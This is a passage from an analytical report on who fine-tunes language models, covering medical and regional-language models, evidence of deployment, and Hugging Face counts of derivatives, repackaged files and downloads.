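Older medical models often performed no better than the general models they were adapted from. Jeong (2024) compared ten of them with their base models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical versions did better in 26.7% of cases and worse in 56.7%. Their developers had continued pretraining on public medical text, and Jeong suggests that general models may already have learned much of what it contains.

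A hospital's own records, like Visa's transactions, are a more promising source of training data. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, a study of South Asian health records, models trained only on public medical tests were unreliable in a new setting, and tuning on local notes improved the results.

The evidence for languages is similar, but there is less of it. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that a SEA-LION model based on Gemma 3 ranked first for Tamil and Filipino on SEA-HELM and fourth overall among 55 models. Google supplied both the base model and the cloud, so it benefits from the model's success. The comparisons published with the newer Nemotron versions cover only Nvidia's models. Tan, a minister in the government that funds SEA-LION, said it was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards."

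Swallow's larger GPT-OSS model scored 0.916 on a test of Japanese conversation, compared with 0.897 for GPT-5.1 and 0.906 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Swallow team warns that the test barely distinguishes between top models. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations, so the Japanese project may no longer lead.

### Evidence of use

Download counts are the most common evidence of use, but they are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because a company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and an automated test can download the same model every day. Malay Mail (2025) reports about 235,000 downloads of SEA-LION by May 2025. In August 2026, the counters on AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, which cover roughly a month, totalled about 7,600 downloads for 17 versions of the model, though a newer release had already appeared by then. The Swallow project's *Open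 Japanese LLMs from academic research and development* reports 2.3 million downloads across 135 models by February 2026, or about 17,000 per model.

In February 2026, a member of Singapore's parliament asked which measures the government used to judge the program behind SEA-LION. In its written reply, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) named two users, Singapore's central bank and the Indonesian technology company GoTo, and gave no figures.

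GoTo built its own family of models on SEA-LION and put one in a voice assistant. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* says that 38 million people a month have access to the assistant through GoTo's payment app. Google doesn't say how many of them have spoken to it.

Governments have mostly announced plans or trials. When EPFL described Ticino's translator, around 100 employees were about to start testing it. According to Digital Government, a Dutch government site, eight ministries with about 26,500 civil servants pledged to join vlam-chat, a government-hosted chatbot planned for launch in 2026. Those civil servants are potential users, and the announcement describes hosting a model, not fine-tuning one. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) shows that a public service can run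 on its own modest hardware, but does not show wide use.

Hospitals have published many experiments with language models but reported few deployments. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) cites a review of language software for sorting emergency patients in which only one study reported putting a model into clinical practice. The review is a few years old, and hospitals may use models without publishing papers about them. But many medical models are released as research. According to its model card, for example, the Swallow project's *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B* has not been validated as a medical device, so a hospital would have to validate it before using it on patients.

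## Individuals and online communities: what public model repositories show

Hobbyists who fine-tune models at home seldom appear in company surveys or research papers, but many publish their models, mainly on Hugging Face. The site had about 3.2 million public models in autumn 2026, and people have published well over a hundred thousand models derived from Qwen alone. Its records are much weaker evidence of how many people fine-tune language models, because the usual totals include files that nobody trained and much of the activity involves images rather than text.

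### How Hugging Face records a derivative

A publisher can name a model's parent on the model's page, and Hugging Face turns this into a tag that software can read. For example, a small Qwen chat model has the tag `base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B`, according to the security company Endor Labs. The middle word, here `finetune`, gives one of four possible relationships to the parent.

| Relationship | What the publisher did | Did this step train any weights? |
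|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trained the parent further and published a complete model | Yes |
| Adapter | Trained a small add-on, usually with LoRA | Yes |
| Merge | Combined the weights of several models by arithmetic | No |
| Quantization | Stored the parent's weights at lower precision | No |

If someone adds a LoRA adapter to the base model's weights before publishing, the result is a complete model and would normally appear as a fine-tune rather than as an adapter. The number of adapters therefore understates how many people use LoRA.

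A model's derivatives can multiply quickly with little training. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, published a 4-bit copy of Meta's 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. The developer EpistemeAI fine-tuned that copy twice, once on data for agents and once with extra data for coding. Both tuned models were then converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and LocalAI offers both files in its model gallery. Meta's model gained five derivatives over three generations, but only two of them involved training. Since EpistemeAI started from a 4-bit copy, it probably used a method like QLoRA.

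A simple count of tags also includes models fine-tuned by the base model's own developer. The chat model in the Endor Labs example comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and is tagged as a fine-tune of another Qwen model.

Laufer and colleagues used these tags to arrange models into family trees. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members in five generations. Of the original's 18 direct children, 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and the other 128 models in the tree all descend from those two. In this family, at least, the quantized copies were mostly for running the model rather than developing it further.

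The team also compared the tags and other descriptive data of related models. On average, two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that publishers tend to make the same changes. For example, many list only English where the parent supported several languages, and many choose a looser licence. The comparison covers only these descriptions, which are often partly written by software, so it doesn't show that the models' weights or answers are alike.

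### How many derivatives Qwen has

Published totals for Qwen in 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000. Hugging Face (2026) gave two counts in its spring report. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covers the fall report in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba gave its own figure to Fortune (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Who counted | What the count covers | Total |
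|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | Derivatives of the Qwen family | More than 113,000 |
| March | Hugging Face | Every model that tags Qwen | More than 200,000 |
| August | Hugging Face | Derivatives of Qwen models | 151,448 |
| August | Alibaba | Derivatives, by its own definition | More than 300,000 |
| November | Hugging Face | Derivatives of Qwen models | More than 170,000 |

Hugging Face's own figures are fairly consistent. According to the summer report, Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. That adds up to between 38,000 and 45,000 by the end of July, which roughly matches the difference between the March and August totals if the March count dates from around New Year.

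Alibaba's total is about twice Hugging Face's. Alibaba may be using a broader definition, since Hugging Face's count nearly doubled in March when it included every model that tagged Qwen. Alibaba could also be counting models on other sites.

Google came second in the summer report with 82,506 derivatives. According to the report, Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama. The third-largest source was Unsloth, whose files are mostly copies of other companies' models. Many of the models built on those copies are therefore indirectly derived from Qwen, so the totals depend on whether each derivative is counted under its immediate parent or the original model.

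Some of these derivatives are only repackaged files. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54. If the total of 151,448 includes them, they make up about 19% of it. The rest would include merges and models compressed into other formats as well as fine-tuned models.

The repackaged share is probably growing. Over the same seven months, the number of repositories that declare the GGUF format rose by 464%, compared with 16% for those that declare Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library for training and running models. A GGUF file is good evidence that people want to keep a model's weights on their own machines, but not that they want to change them.

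None of these totals counts people. One account can publish hundreds of models, and one project can publish the same model at several stages of training. Even if a different person had made each of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, those people would be little more than 1% of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025.

### A stricter count

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tried to remove some of this noise. They track about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, and leave out image generators and models that only classify or index text. They count a derivative if it passes three tests:

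1. Its tag names one of the tracked models as its parent.
2. It has more than five downloads over its lifetime.
3. It isn't a re-upload in GGUF or MLX, a format for Apple computers.

By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Developers who publish derivatives evidently switch base models quickly when a better one appears. Because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, many older derivatives in the cumulative totals are probably no longer in use.

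Qwen's lead also looks much larger in the monthly shares than in the totals. Google has more than half as many derivatives as Qwen in Hugging Face's summer count, but its Gemma models accounted for only about 10% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count. Both results can be right because Hugging Face counts all the derivatives of Google's models over many years, including those of popular models for indexing and classifying text that Google published long before Gemma.

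Qwen's share jumped in June 2024, which Lambert and Brand attribute mostly to spam that had passed the filter requiring more than five downloads. A publisher or an automated program can easily download a model six times.

The filters can also remove real fine-tuning. EpistemeAI lists Unsloth's copy of Llama as the parent of its two models. Unsloth isn't among the developers whose models Lambert and Brand list, so a count restricted to direct children of tracked models would probably miss both. Unsloth's copies are popular starting points for people with a single graphics card, so the stricter count may leave out many hobbyists.

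### What individuals publish

The best-known accounts often belong to people who repackage models. An individual who publishes as bartowski converted one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights, into GGUF files. Hugging Face had recorded more than 3.5 million downloads of this version by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek did the training, but the repository's owner is classified as a user in the data, so these count towards individuals' share of downloads.

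A repackaged version can have many more downloads than the original. In autumn 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and 1.38 million for a research group's compressed GGUF version. A model called flint had 14,000, and Unsloth's GGUF version of it had 178,000. One person's requests for several files may inflate some of these numbers, but the pattern makes sense because few people can run a model with 763 billion weights at full precision, and many more can run a compressed one.

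Hobbyists fine-tune language models for role-play, fiction writing, coding and use as private assistants. Hugging Face's tags record a model's task, such as text generation, but not these purposes, so they can't show how common each one is. Some variants have had their safety training removed, but publishers label them too inconsistently for a reliable count.

Image models account for much of the rest. After Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out in 2022, thousands of people published adapters that reproduce an artistic style or a particular subject. Laufer and colleagues found that in mid-2025, FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, had more models derived directly from it than any other model on the site. LoRA suits this hobby because an artist can store many styles as small files and use them all with one copy of the base model.

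As a group, individuals ranked fourth among the creators of new trending models in 2025, according to Hugging Face. But the site's data does not clearly separate individuals from companies. One version of its records lists Kimi-K2-Instruct, with 1.5 million downloads, as the work of a user, although its publisher, Moonshot AI, is a large company. The same records list Unsloth as a company, while Hugging Face's summer report calls it a community account.

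凤凰网 reports that programs identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, counting datasets and small apps as well as models. People presumably set most of these agents to work. But if one hobbyist can have an agent tune and publish ten models in an evening, the number of new models will become an increasingly poor measure of how many people are involved.

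### Downloads of individuals' models

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured what people download rather than what they publish. Four members of the team work at Hugging Face, and the study uses the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

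Each percentage in the next table is a share of downloads in that period. A model can use several training methods or none of those listed.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who published the model** | | | | |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| **How its makers produced it** | | | | |
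| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Unaffiliated users overtook companies in 2025, with about 39% of downloads. The data cover every kind of model, so they don't show that unaffiliated users dominate language models. Most of the rise in unaffiliated users' share happened in 2023, when image generators accounted for 27.9% of downloads and text generators for 11.0%. The share of downloads going to unaffiliated users has changed little since then.

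A few accounts also have a large effect on the totals. Over the whole period, one user, Bingsu, had 5.3% of downloads, about a seventh of the total for unaffiliated users. Almost all of those downloads came from two repositories of models that detect objects in pictures. One repository has "mirror" in its name, so it is probably a copy of someone else's work.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small part of a model or a small addition to it. The 8.8% figure is its share of downloads, not of models. The figure includes adapters for artistic styles, so it doesn't measure how often people use LoRA with language models.

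The figure also covers only popular models. Human annotators had to work out how each model was trained, so Longpre and colleagues did this only for 2,875 of the most downloaded models. The figure therefore leaves out adapters that people share with a few dozen friends, however many of these there are.

Quantization grew much faster than adapter training and overtook it in 2025. Among models less than a year old, over 22% of recent downloads came from groups that specialize in repackaging models, such as the communities around LM Studio, which runs language models at home, and ComfyUI, which generates images. Longpre and colleagues call these groups intermediaries because they turn a developer's release into something ordinary users can run. Their popularity again suggests that many more people want to run a model on their own computer than to train one.

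### How concentrated downloads are

Hugging Face's spring report says that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads and make up 0.01% of the models on the site. The 49.6% figure appears to come from a study by Longpre and colleagues, but there it refers to the 2,875 models that annotators examined. These were the models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. They made up about 0.15% of the site's 1.88 million models at the time, 15 times the share that Hugging Face gives.

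Downloads are still very concentrated. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports a July 2026 count covering the 3,000 most downloaded models, in which the top 100 have 53.4% of the group's downloads. The claim that 200 models take about half of all downloads may therefore be roughly true of recent, unfiltered figures, even though the study behind the 49.6% figure doesn't support it.

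Automated programs account for some of this concentration. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models on a server. Its developers' automatic tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small model that few people still used. The most downloaded model in Friedman's count, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers for search systems. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes, according to The AI Wire. Many programs probably download it whenever they start on a new machine.

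To reduce this distortion, Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads of models less than a year old. This works well for following new releases, but it leaves out people who still use an older model because it does what they need.

Sources also disagree on how many models have passed 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted about 851,000 by August 2025. A year later, Hugging Face wrote in its summer report that 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. A model's lifetime total can't fall, and publishers are unlikely to have deleted half of the more popular models. The two sources must define a download differently, so combining their counts would not give a reliable trend.

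By either count, hundreds of thousands of public models have barely been used outside the account that published them. Many are probably practice runs. These show that someone could train and publish a model, but not that the model was useful.

### Models missing from the records

A derivative has no recorded link to its model family if its publisher leaves out the parent's name. Such models may explain part of the gap of about 87,000 between the two Qwen totals from March. The chat model in the Endor Labs example also has the tag `qwen2`, which names its type of network. A search for that tag could find tuned Qwen models whose publishers didn't name the parent. It would also find Alibaba's original models and any models trained from scratch with the same design, so the larger total isn't simply a corrected version of the smaller one.

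These counts omit private models. A hobbyist who tunes a model on personal letters has good reason to keep the adapter on one computer, and a writer may never upload a model trained on unpublished drafts. The counts also omit models tuned through closed services, because users never receive the weights. The gap is even larger for companies. Intercom and Visa have each described a heavily used tuned model, but neither model would add to Hugging Face's totals unless the company published the weights.

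These omissions lower the total and the repackaged files raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A better estimate of how many individuals fine-tune would count accounts instead of models. It would include only accounts that had published a model they trained themselves, and would separate language models from image models and people from companies. Hugging Face has most of the records needed, but someone would have to check a random sample of accounts by hand, because the tags alone don't show who trained each model. Even then, the result would be a minimum, since it would miss everyone who fine-tunes models but never publishes one.
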